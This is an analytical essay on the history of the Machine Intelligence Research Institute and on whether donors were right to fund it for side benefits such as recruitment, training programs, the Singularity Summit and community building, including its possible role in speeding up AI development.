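# Funding MIRI for its side benefits: training, recruitment and community building

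## What MIRI is, and what it means to fund it for its side benefits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California. It is among the oldest organisations working on the danger that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, lose control of them and die out as a result. For several years its main activity was mathematical research. Some funders doubted that the mathematics would help, and gave money partly because MIRI had drawn newcomers into the study of AI risk, helped other organisations to start and given early researchers somewhere to meet.

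MIRI received a lot of money for an organization in a small field. By July 2022, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) had given it over $14.7 million, and two smaller funders had given about $1.5 million between them. These figures come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good.

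### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI now says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human machines. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily care about what people care about. The institute then turned most of its research to this problem, which it called Friendly AI and researchers now call alignment.

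For the next decade the institute did more persuading than research. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI, and the community blog LessWrong grew out of them. From 2006 the institute also organised a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the first twelve years as "largely focused on movement-building", work that had produced supporters and possible researchers. The institute now judged this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

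That month Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). The institute's training courses in clear thinking passed to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) wrote that it had been doing three things and would now do only research, most of it mathematical.

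The research program that followed is called agent foundations. It studies how an idealised agent, meaning any system that forms beliefs and acts on goals, should reason, make decisions and remain open to correction by the people in charge of it. A typical question is how confident a machine should be in a mathematical statement that it has had no time to prove. MIRI largely left the AI systems of the day to others and chose its problems by asking what would stay unsolved even if the whole task were much easier (MIRI, 2015). It hoped that theory worked out in simplified settings would later give engineers something to build on, and argued that in earlier research programs such theory had come decades before practical methods.

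By MIRI's own account, its research did not succeed in time. From 2017 it tried more engineering-heavy approaches alongside the mathematics, and by 2020 its leaders doubted that their own directions, or anyone else's, would succeed soon enough. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into public communication, and it now argues that the world should stop developing AI until someone has solved alignment. On its history page, MIRI concedes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" but also claims "a central role in building the field". Research that came too late could still have some value, but anyone defending the old grants today has to rely a good deal on the claim about building the field.

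### The argument and the benefits it counts

A secondary rationale is a reason for a grant other than the value of the grantee's main work. For example, a town council might subsidise a losing football club because match days fill the restaurants. MIRI's main work was research, and the argument is that the money was well spent even if the mathematics came to nothing, because MIRI brought people into the field and held an early community together.

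The argument has a strong and a weak version, and defenders do not always make clear which they mean. In the strong version, the side benefits alone justify the whole cost. In the weak version, they make up the difference when the research by itself falls somewhat short of justifying it. If a donor thinks a dollar spent on MIRI's research does as much good as 60 cents spent on the best alternative, the side benefits need to be worth only the other 40 cents. Open Philanthropy used the weak version in 2016, when it gave side benefits as one of several reasons for a grant.

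The most direct of these benefits is people, including researchers whom MIRI recruited or trained through a "talent pipeline", meaning programs that find newcomers, teach them and place them in AI safety work. Others never did research. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started the charity evaluator GiveWell, people from the circle later identified with effective altruism introduced them to the idea of AI risk, and in particular to the views of Yudkowsky and MIRI. Holden Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy. Counting only researchers would leave him out, though his coming to take AI risk seriously may have affected the field's funding more than any mathematician's did.

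MIRI was also early to write about value alignment, the problem of giving a machine goals that match what people want. Open Philanthropy credits it with doing so publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid the subject much attention. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*, an essay from its 2015 fundraising drive, points out that Yudkowsky's ideas are cited prominently in the 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook and in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. MIRI is an interested party, but citations in two influential books are decent evidence of influence. It is odd to call this a side benefit, though, because MIRI listed writing up the problems among its most important accomplishments, along with starting work on them and getting people interested. It is a side benefit only for a donor who values MIRI's statement of the problem but doubts its mathematical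 approach to solving it.

MIRI also helped to start other organisations, of which CFAR is the main one. Open Philanthropy names CFAR and SPARC, a summer program for mathematically gifted school students, as grantees that had received substantial early support from MIRI. A tally that includes these organisations can count a researcher who entered the field through CFAR twice, once as a recruit and again as part of what CFAR achieved.

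The last kind of benefit is community anchoring. A young field needs places to meet, a shared vocabulary and a way for people to find each other. The Summits and LessWrong provided some of this. After 2013, MIRI's workshops did too, along with MIRIx, a program that paid for groups around the world to hold their own workshops. This benefit is the hardest to measure, because people who meet at a conference and start a project years later seldom record where they met.

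### Five tests

Even if all of these benefits are real, whether they justify a grant depends on the answers to five questions.

A program's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a logic student attends a MIRI workshop in 2015 and takes up safety research that autumn. She had already read Bostrom's book and written to two professors about the subject, and without the workshop she would have started in 2017. The workshop's counterfactual impact is two years of her work, although listing her among its alumni seems to credit it with her whole career.

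Whether others would have done MIRI's work depends heavily on the date. It is hard to say who else would have done it in 2001. By 2013 MIRI was cutting its public outreach, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were taking it up and had more prestige. A year later MIRI (2014) also named the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among those to whom it would leave most of that work. MIRI thus seems to have accepted that others would have filled the gap, but some of them owed their interest to MIRI. MIRI reports that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, cites MIRI as a key source for his views on AI risk. Whether the field would have grown without MIRI after 2013 therefore depends partly on how much MIRI had done to start it by then.

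A program can pass the counterfactual test and still deserve only part of the credit for a new safety researcher. A programmer might discover LessWrong, go to a CFAR workshop, take advice from a careers charity and win a fellowship from a fourth organisation. If he would have stayed in his old job had any one of them been missing, all four can truthfully report that they made the difference, but adding up their reports would count four new researchers instead of one. The rule for splitting the credit can change the result severalfold. MIRI acknowledged the problem in general terms in 2015, when it wrote that it shared the credit for the recent popularity of safety research with Bostrom, the Future of Life Institute, Russell, Tallinn and others.

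The third question is whether an extra dollar buys more of the benefit. Suppose an institute has already paid for its summer school when a donor, impressed by the school, gives it $100,000. The same twenty students attend, and the money is used to hire another mathematician. Something like this could easily have happened at MIRI, which expected its 2013 workshops to cost only about $5,000 each and described itself as short of money for hiring researchers. If that was still true when the larger grants came, the extra money went mostly to research, which the sceptical donor doubted.

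A grant can also reward benefits that already exist, as a prize does. There is a sensible case for this, because people will take up a neglected problem more readily if they expect funders to compensate them later for their sacrifice, and in 2000 there was hardly anyone to pay for work on AI risk. But a reward encourages others only if they know about it and believe the practice will continue. To justify a reward, a donor has to show that MIRI did the good in question, whereas funding further benefits requires a forecast that MIRI will produce them again. The past is a weaker guide when the organisation has changed its activities, as MIRI did in 2013 when it gave up most of its movement-building. Open Philanthropy had both motives in 2016. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early contributions, and it also expected further good effects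 of a kind nobody could predict.

Anyone who counts the indirect benefits of MIRI's outreach has to count the indirect harms too. A provocative lecture might win over three students but also convince a professor that the subject is for cranks, so that she steers her next ten students away from it. Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Other harms are easier to overlook. Able mathematicians who spend years on a dead end could have done other work, and a student who learns from MIRI that smarter-than-human AI will be the most significant event in history may decide to help build it.

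If $500,000 given to a research institute brings in five newcomers as a side benefit, but the same sum spent on stipends and teaching would bring in fifteen, the donor has chosen badly unless the research is worth the other ten. It would be somewhat surprising if an organisation set up to do mathematics were also the cheapest recruiter. The cost of MIRI's own workshops suggests that the alternatives could be cheap. A workshop for four to eight participants cost $5,000, or about $600 to $1,250 per person, though that probably leaves out the salaries of the staff who ran it. MIRI's *2013 in Review* also judged some "indirect" forms of outreach to be fairly cost-effective, though MIRI cut its outreach overall that year and had not yet gathered much data on the effects.

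However, the comparison is only fair if the alternative existed at the time. In its 2015 essay, MIRI told donors that there were few direct opportunities to bring entirely new people into the field. MIRI was asking for money, but the claim is plausible because MATS, the large research fellowship that is now the obvious alternative, did not begin until 2021–22.

### Recruiting by persuasion

It is doubtful that a donor could, even in principle, pay for only MIRI's research or only its side benefits, though these tests treat the two as separate goods. People joined because someone had persuaded them that advanced AI was dangerous and that there was useful work to do about it now, and the work on offer was MIRI's. The papers were also recruiting material. In 2015 MIRI wrote that it hoped to interest many more researchers by publishing in prominent places. If it had dropped its research to recruit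 full time, it would have had much less work to offer recruits.

A defender can welcome this, because it means part of the research budget paid for recruitment and should not be judged on theorems alone. A critic can reply that if the research direction was a mistake, MIRI attracted people by convincing them of something mistaken, and the value of the recruitment depends on what they did next. A mathematician who came for agent foundations and moved three years later to testing the safety of working AI systems is a gain on almost anyone's view, while one who spent ten years on problems that led nowhere may be a loss, yet both appear on the list of alumni as successes.

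MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013 partly because a mathematician can quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and may want to work on it without sharing MIRI's view of its importance. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours of its being posted online. It is less clear that people drawn in this way stay in the field once they have solved the problem or tired of it.

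The entanglement is also awkward for the funder. A donor who thinks the research will fail, but funds it because it attracts talented people, is relying on those people to be more hopeful than the donor is. Open Philanthropy at least published its doubts on the page announcing its 2016 grant, where any potential recruit could read them.

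## 2000–2012: the Singularity Institute as a meeting place

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, produced little of the mathematics that funders later doubted in its first twelve years. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff for GiveWell in early 2011, the institute was spending around $500,000 a year, less than half of it on its four full-time salaries. Donors in this period were mostly paying for essays, a blog, a yearly conference and a house that hosted visitors, which made up most of the institute's output and were later called side benefits.

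### Essays, a blog and a conference

Yudkowsky began with engineering. In 2001 the institute published his design document *Creating Friendly AI* and started work on Flare, a programming language for building AI, which it dropped in 2003. According to Timelines Wiki, he told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was already planning a book on rationality to attract talented people.

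Yudkowsky ended up writing blog posts, now known as the Sequences. Many first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, where readers could publish their own essays and vote on other people's. Many later visitors to the institute had first heard of it on LessWrong. A year later he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which Harry reasons like a scientist. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through the novel. A later survey was meant to measure how much Yudkowsky's writing had also influenced researchers.

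The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford on 13 May 2006, and then one every year in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. The speakers included AI researchers, philosophers, entrepreneurs and futurists. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations in the winter before the first summit and joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. By early 2011 he was its largest source of money, having given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised in the previous year.

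The Summit's contribution to the field is hard to estimate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and by then a donor, told Karnofsky that he valued it as a venue for discussing and spreading the ideas (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). The institute's director later gave two examples of people the Summit had brought in: Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote an academic analysis of the "singularity", the point at which machines might begin to improve themselves very quickly. Both are good examples, but we cannot tell from them how many other people attended the six conferences and did nothing further.

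The Summit also made slightly more money than it cost, so it needed little support from donors. People could attend by buying a ticket, without donating to the institute. Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky said he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor, but he would attend that year's Summit and encouraged interested readers to do the same.

The institute sold the Summit, its largest public gathering, to Singularity University in December 2012. Some supporters welcomed the sale because the institute could now concentrate on research, while others feared that the new owner would dilute the conference's concern with the long term. Payments from the sale continued until about the middle of 2015, when MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* listed them among the sources of money that had allowed it to expand its research. People who gave to MIRI in 2014 because they admired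 the Summit were not funding the conference, which MIRI no longer owned.

### The visiting fellows

The institute ran a summer intern program in 2008 and replaced it the next year with a more ambitious one. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* offered a summer in the Bay Area working on projects with like-minded people, and some chance of staying on. Fifteen LessWrong readers spent the summer of 2009 in a large house in Santa Clara, and from then on the institute took visiting fellows year-round, for one week to three months.

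Applicants sent a short email with a résumé. The institute wanted able people who were interested in rationality and hoped to reduce the risk of human extinction, and it urged those who feared they were not good enough to write anyway. It paid for flights, food and lodging. Fellows worked on decision theory, wrote conference papers and popular articles, and improved the LessWrong wiki. Anna Salamon, who ran the program at first, also invited them to think about long-term careers, and told applicants that working with the group had transformed her world.

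By early 2011 Jasen Murray was running the program, which cost about $15,000 a month. Over a year that would come to $180,000, more than a third of the institute's spending. The institute estimated that each fellow cost about $1,000 a month in living expenses and travel, not counting staff time or the $1,500 monthly stipends that a few received. The staff told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations."

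If that was right, recruitment cost other donors very little. It is less clear what they got for it, because the program could pay for itself through a fellow who persuaded a rich friend to donate but never became a researcher. Reliable figures exist for the size of the first group and the monthly cost, but not for the total number of fellows or the number who later worked on AI safety.

People close to the program disagreed about its purpose. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one person recalled that the main aim had been to find and develop people for useful roles, including replacements for the existing managers. Another had never heard of this aim and doubted that it had existed at the time. According to this commenter, the staff gave fellows points for writing conference papers, collecting votes on LessWrong, cleaning the house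 and giving people lifts, but not for other administrative work or for taking on management. The commenter also recalled offering to help run the institute and being told that they were "too competent" and should start another business.

These are two people's memories, written during an argument, but a scoring system that rewarded fellows for blog posts would have encouraged them to write blog posts, strengthening the institute's online community more than its staff. The institute nevertheless found its next director through a similar route. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running the institute by November.

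An extra donation would probably not have expanded any of this at the time. When Karnofsky asked in February 2011 whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it. They were also going to close the program at the end of March.

### From a boot camp to CFAR and SPARC

A "Rationality Bootcamp" succeeded the fellowship and ran from June to mid-August 2011. The subject changed too, because the bootcamp taught general reasoning and decision-making skills that people could apply to AI risk or anything else. Shorter camps followed, and in spring 2012 the institute announced that its training group would become a separate organisation, CFAR, which Salamon co-founded. Muehlhauser later said he helped launch CFAR partly because the institute's staff needed to become more rational themselves.

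SPARC, the summer program for school students, first ran in 2012 with help from CFAR's circle. Its pupils were years away from doing research, so nobody could have judged it by results when the institute was supporting it. Open Philanthropy later counted the institute's early support for SPARC and CFAR in its favour. How much credit the institute deserves depends on what that support involved. It largely supplied CFAR's staff, method and first participants, so it is reasonable to give it a large share of the credit for what CFAR achieved in its first year or two. That share should shrink as CFAR raised its own money and hired its own teachers.

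### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's reply

GiveWell had received repeated requests to evaluate the institute, and on 11 May 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it. He published the critique only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. His choice is rather good evidence, from a critic, that LessWrong had become a meeting place. The people he thanked for reading a draft included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Cari Tuna, a founder of the philanthropy that became Open Philanthropy.

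Most of the critique concerned the institute's ideas. Karnofsky thought that even a superintelligence whose designers had proved it "Friendly" would lead to disaster with a probability above 90%, because the designers would be trusting a complicated, untested theory. He also criticised the institute for assuming that an advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts on goals. He expected "tools" instead. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. He thought that tools would be much safer, and that the institute was steering people towards the more dangerous design. He also thought the future of AI was so hard to predict that a theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would most likely be irrelevant.

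He also criticised the organisation for having few impressive achievements or endorsements, and for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund and wait for a better option. But he thought the case for giving the institute some money was stronger than the case for its existing level of funding.

Karnofsky hardly considered whether the institute was worth funding as a recruiter. He listed LessWrong posts and rationality training among activities that "don't seem connected to the core goals", and he doubted that they were reaching the people most likely to matter in building advanced AI. He mentioned one possible defence, that a more rational public would eventually give the institute more and better support. But he wrote that the institute would then need to test whether it really had any special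 insight into rationality, and he saw no sign that it was doing so. He also guessed that Thiel, the institute's largest donor, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil might be backing it because of the Summit or a general enthusiasm for ambitious technology, which would mean that Thiel was already funding it for its side benefits.

Muehlhauser conceded many of the complaints about management but defended the movement-building. He argued that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of able, altruistic people large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians. Neither had existed, and essays, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit were ways to get them. He also argued that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, since it had already gathered attention, donors and staff, although he admitted that it had also acquired a somewhat bad reputation.

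Karnofsky then replied to this point, which his critique had mostly passed over. Donors can easily judge a group with a narrow research task, he argued, because they can see what it promised and whether it delivered. They can check much less about a group that says it is building a community, so he thought they should demand stronger evidence that it is exceptionally good. He had read the Sequences and the novel and attended the Summit, and enjoyed all three, but he did not think they were enough evidence.

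Muehlhauser and Karnofsky disagreed partly about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser compared it with other groups working on AI risk, of which there were hardly any, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. The institute does well in Muehlhauser's comparison because in 2012 someone who wanted to recruit people to this cause had few other places to send money. That does not show that the recruitment was worth its cost, and Muehlhauser supported his case with a few names and no figures. Karnofsky's demand for evidence was fair, but the donor-advised fund he recommended would not have recruited anyone while the money sat in it. Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this, and Open Philanthropy became MIRI's largest documented funder.

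### Alexander's case: Legg, Tallinn and Thiel

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had been part of the LessWrong community, made a fuller case for the institute's influence in 2014. *Tumblr on MIRI*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, answered a physicist working in machine learning who had dismissed MIRI as mainly a producer of fan fiction and blog posts. Alexander disclosed that he had done odd jobs for MIRI a few years earlier.

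Alexander noted that in about a decade the intelligence explosion had gone from crackpottery to a subject that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk discussed in public, and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller. He also named people in influential positions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had received a grant from the institute for his early work and had once called it "the best hope that we have". Legg was pivotal in persuading Google to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind. Press reports named Thiel and Tallinn, MIRI's largest and third-largest donors, as people who would hold Google to the board's recommendations.

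The physicist replied that all this was publicity and fundraising. He argued that famous cosmologists do not make AI researchers pay attention, and that companies with no sound science behind them also attract rich backers. He counted six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations in MIRI's whole history. Alexander answered that outreach had been one of MIRI's main purposes until about 2013, so spreading the idea was itself a success, just as Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* was a success for a campaign about climate change. I think Alexander is right about the early years, because the institute had barely begun the research that a count of papers measures.

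But he admitted that he could not show MIRI caused the change. His argument required "a certain level of faith", because Legg, Tallinn and Thiel might have pushed for the same ethics board if they had never heard of MIRI. He assumed that an organisation is probably doing something right if it sets out to spread a very strange idea and the idea then spreads. This is reasonable, but it only makes some influence likely and does not establish how much. Bostrom, who did a great deal to spread the idea, had been publishing on superintelligence since the 1990s.

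The three men also differ a good deal when we ask what each would have done without the institute.

Tallinn is the best example. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its arguments, and became a donor when he found none. Since he looked for reasons to reject the arguments, he probably didn't believe them beforehand. Another author, such as Bostrom, who was making related arguments at Oxford, might have reached him later. But a delay of even two or three years would have mattered, because Tallinn helped to found the Cambridge centre in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

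Legg is a weaker case. He had worked on general AI at Ben Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000, when the institute was new, and he would very likely have become an AI researcher anyway. The institute may have made him take the risks more seriously, and its grant may have helped him at an awkward time. It therefore deserves only part of the credit for Legg's part in creating the ethics board. The board's value is also uncertain, because Google did not publish its membership.

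Thiel gave a lot of money, but he probably never accepted the institute's view of AI. After hearing him speak at Summits, Karnofsky had the impression that Thiel wanted innovation in general to go faster, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Thiel's donations kept the institute going, which is a benefit if the institute's work was good, but they are not evidence that it changed his mind.

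### DeepMind and the other side of the account

The network also helped people who wanted to build advanced AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August. According to a December 2023 New York Times article, Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's San Francisco house and used their shared interest in chess to get his attention. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind and became its first major investors. Tallinn also invested early.

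My guess is that the Summit sped up Thiel's investment in DeepMind, but it is less likely that DeepMind would have failed without it. Hassabis told the newspaper that he had been preparing for the meeting for a year, so he might well have found another way to reach Thiel. But very few investors in 2010 would put money into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, and the Summit brought one of them together with founders who wanted to build it.

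Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much larger claim in February 2023, writing on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew why he had started OpenAI, so that part deserves some weight, but he was less well placed to know how DeepMind got its money. He also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, by then a prominent opponent of OpenAI's work, and his short post was not a careful ranking of causes.

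Still, the mechanism is plausible. Some ambitious people who heard the institute's message concluded that they should make smarter-than-human machines safe, and others concluded that they should build them first. The institute could not limit a conference or a blog to the first group.

The institute was aware of part of this danger. In 2011 its staff told Karnofsky they were reluctant to publish technical insights or develop commercial products, because general knowledge about building AGI could work directly against their mission. Yet in the same interview, as a sign of outside approval, they said that Google had hired a friend of their community for its AGI team and might soon hire another. By their own reasoning, sending able people to a company trying to build AGI could do more harm than publishing a paper.

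Even a small acceleration might cancel a lot of recruitment. For example, if the institute's network brought in fifteen safety researchers who would otherwise never have joined the field, and each works for ten years, it added 150 years of research. If it also brought advanced AI forward by two months, and a thousand people are working on safety when it arrives, the field loses about 167 years of research, slightly more than it gained. If the acceleration was only one week, the loss is about 19 years, far less than the gain. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real ones. But leaving acceleration out of the tally amounts to assuming it was zero, which is hard to defend given the DeepMind story.

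The effect may have been small. Much of the progress behind modern AI came from university groups with no connection to the institute, including the Toronto team whose image-recognition program started the deep learning boom in 2012. After that, somebody would have put large sums into AI anyway. It may also help that some of the people in charge had heard the warnings early. If DeepMind had not existed, a company whose founders had never thought about the danger might have taken its place, and that company would probably not have asked Google for an ethics board.

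But AI developers who worry about the technology can make a race worse. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to control AI. OpenAI and Google have competed ever since. MIRI now wants everyone to stop developing AI, so on its own view any help its network gave to either company did serious harm.

If it is unfair to blame MIRI for such effects because nobody can trace them, it is also hard to credit MIRI with the ethics board, since the evidence is of the same kind and involves the same people. Legg would probably have gone into AI without the institute. If that reduces its responsibility for DeepMind, it must also reduce its credit for whatever Legg did there to make AI safer.

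## 2013–2016: workshops and the first summer fellowships

When MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, it gave up its yearly conference but kept bringing people together on a smaller scale. By the end of 2016 it had run 18 research workshops, paid for dozens of gatherings organised by local groups, run two summer fellowships with CFAR and co-hosted a three-week colloquium. Unlike the Summits, these events were for people who might do the research, mostly mathematicians and computer scientists. MIRI published the names of many who came, so we can follow some of them and ask what difference an event made.

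### The research workshops

The model for the workshops was a week in Berkeley in November 2012, when Yudkowsky worked with three guests: Paul Christiano from UC Berkeley, and Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff from Google. They worked on the "Löbian obstacle". A machine that reasons by formal proof cannot prove that its own method of proof is reliable, so it seems to have no good grounds for trusting a successor that reasons the same way. This is a problem if advanced AI systems will rewrite themselves, because each version has to approve the next.

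Five workshops followed in 2013, four lasting about a week and one lasting three weeks. At the three-week workshop, in April, participants built on earlier work by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire to produce a paper on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The paper describes programs that read each other's source code and cooperate once they can prove that the other will cooperate too.

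The totals below are counts of the names in MIRI's *Research Workshops*. They include MIRI's own staff but exclude the local groups, the fellowships and the colloquium.

| Year | Workshops | Places filled | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 | 55 | 35 |
| 2014 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2015 | 6 | 64 | 44 |
| 2016 | 6 | 59 | 33 |

Over the four years, 83 people filled 187 places, so total attendance was more than double the number of people reached. LaVictoire alone filled 15 places, most of them after he joined the staff.

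MIRI held one workshop in 2014, for nine people who had all attended before. According to its *2014 review* (2015), it ran only one so that its researchers could write up old results and it could concentrate on recruiting. MIRI had begun the year with open problems but very few people to work on them, and it spent most of its research program's effort on attracting newcomers and helping them learn the material. Donors to MIRI's research in 2014 were thus mostly paying for recruitment, so for that year it is rather misleading to call recruitment a side benefit.

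The six workshops of 2015 were introductory. Each lasted three days and covered one topic, such as decision theory or how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. The same four MIRI researchers attended all six, and 40 outsiders attended one each. Five of the 40 had been to a workshop in 2013, and the other 35 were newcomers. But many of the newcomers were already interested. By March 2015, before MIRI had sent out all the invitations, about 25 promising researchers had confirmed that they wanted to come to an introductory workshop that summer.

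In 2016 MIRI held three workshops on agent foundations and three on machine learning. The machine learning workshops were part of a second research agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on systems closer to those that companies were building. They attracted people who would have had little reason to attend a workshop on the Löbian obstacle.

### MIRIx

MIRIx, MIRI's program for local groups, began in 2014 and was open to mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers. MIRI reimbursed the organisers and asked little of them. A few friends could read MIRI's papers together, "scribble some ideas on whiteboards" and go out to dinner, while more ambitious groups could spend several days on one problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting or had one join by Skype.

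MIRI said it funded MIRIx workshops to get more people thinking about AI safety, to find people to invite to its main workshops, and to find people to hire. By early 2015, 14 MIRIx groups were active and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop. MIRI sponsored 36 of these workshops in 2015 and dozens more the year after (MIRI 2016). It also began to pay particularly productive participants for part-time research.

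MIRIx participants were at very different stages. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford hosted one workshop and listed Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Christiano among those present. MIRIx cannot have introduced Bostrom to the problem of superintelligence. There was also a group in Zagreb, where probably nobody else would have paid for students to discuss the subject, so one recruit from there would be better evidence for the program than eight well-known participants from Oxford. MIRI reported the number of groups and participants, but not how many participants went on to do research.

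### The summer fellowships

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was a more serious attempt at training. CFAR and MIRI organised the first one at short notice and held it over three weeks in July 2015, to help mathematicians and computer scientists contribute to alignment research. CFAR interviewed applicants and looked for mathematical ability but set no formal requirements.

The second program, in the summer of 2016, was smaller and lasted 16 days. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), its 14 attendees included undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. They went through four phases:

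1. CFAR ran a four-day retreat, and a rest day followed.
2. MIRI taught a two-day course on its research agenda.
3. Participants spent three days working together on research topics, much as they would have at a MIRI workshop, and then had another day off.
4. In the last three days they practised forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies what makes predictions accurate. They also talked individually with MIRI researchers, planned future research, and discussed "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system might fail or be attacked.

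Only five of the 16 days dealt directly with MIRI's research, too little time to train a logician. The program could more easily change what people wanted to do, whom they knew and what MIRI knew about them. MIRI described the main purpose as developing problem-solving skills and giving a crash course in its projects. In *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), MIRI also called the program a retreat where its staff and potential collaborators could get to know each other.

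The division of time is good news for a donor who doubted agent foundations. An attendee who found the mathematics unconvincing still went home knowing 13 other people interested in AI risk and with some practice in forecasting, which would be worth something to the field even if MIRI's research led nowhere.

### Who got a job, and would they have got it anyway?

MIRI reported that the 2015 fellowship, its first, had produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers. Others joined later, so a count made after one year misses some recruits. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) lists Nick Tarleton among the new staff. He was formerly lead architect at a search startup and had worked with MIRI at the 2015 fellowship.

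MIRI's hiring figures also leave out anyone who went to work on AI safety elsewhere. This is a serious gap for the argument about side benefits, because a donor who thinks MIRI's research will fail gains little when a talented person joins MIRI. That donor should care most about people who learned about the problem from MIRI and then worked on it elsewhere.

Even for the people MIRI did hire, we need to know whether the program trained them or selected them. It trained them if they left able or willing to do work they would not otherwise have done. It selected them if it picked out people already headed for this work and put them in touch with an employer. Selection is useful, because good people start sooner and the employer makes fewer mistakes. But we should credit a program that only selects with the months it saved, whereas we can credit one that turns an algebraist into a safety researcher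 with years of her work.

Scott Garrabrant is the fellowship's best-known success. He was finishing a mathematics doctorate at UCLA when he attended in July 2015, and MIRI (2015) called him one of the program's most impressive attendees. He joined MIRI's staff that December. The next year he developed logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI thought this was possibly its most significant technical result.

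However, MIRI's review of 2014 lists Garrabrant among the researchers who visited that year to work on its problems, and he attended the first introductory workshop in May 2015. He was therefore doing MIRI's kind of research before the fellowship existed. The three weeks in July may have persuaded him to make a career of it, or persuaded MIRI to offer him a job. The fellowship probably led him to start somewhat earlier, with more confidence on both sides. That could still be valuable if it brought logical induction forward, but only to someone who thinks logical induction matters.

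Bárász was even more involved with MIRI before its 2015 summer events, which MIRI wrote "directly resulted" in job offers to him and Garrabrant. He had been one of the four people at the first workshop, in 2012, had come back three times by May 2014, and was the lead author of the prisoner's dilemma paper. He also had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so MIRI hardly needed a summer program to notice his talent. In December 2015 he put off joining until 2016, and in October 2016 MIRI was still expecting him, so for these years he counts as an offer, not a hire.

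MIRI as a whole may deserve more credit for these two than its 2015 events do. If the 2014 visit got Garrabrant interested, MIRI changed his career the year before the fellowship. A donor deciding whether to reward MIRI for its past work can count that. But for a donor who gave in 2015 to produce more researchers like him, what matters is how much the 2015 events added, which for these two was probably not very much.

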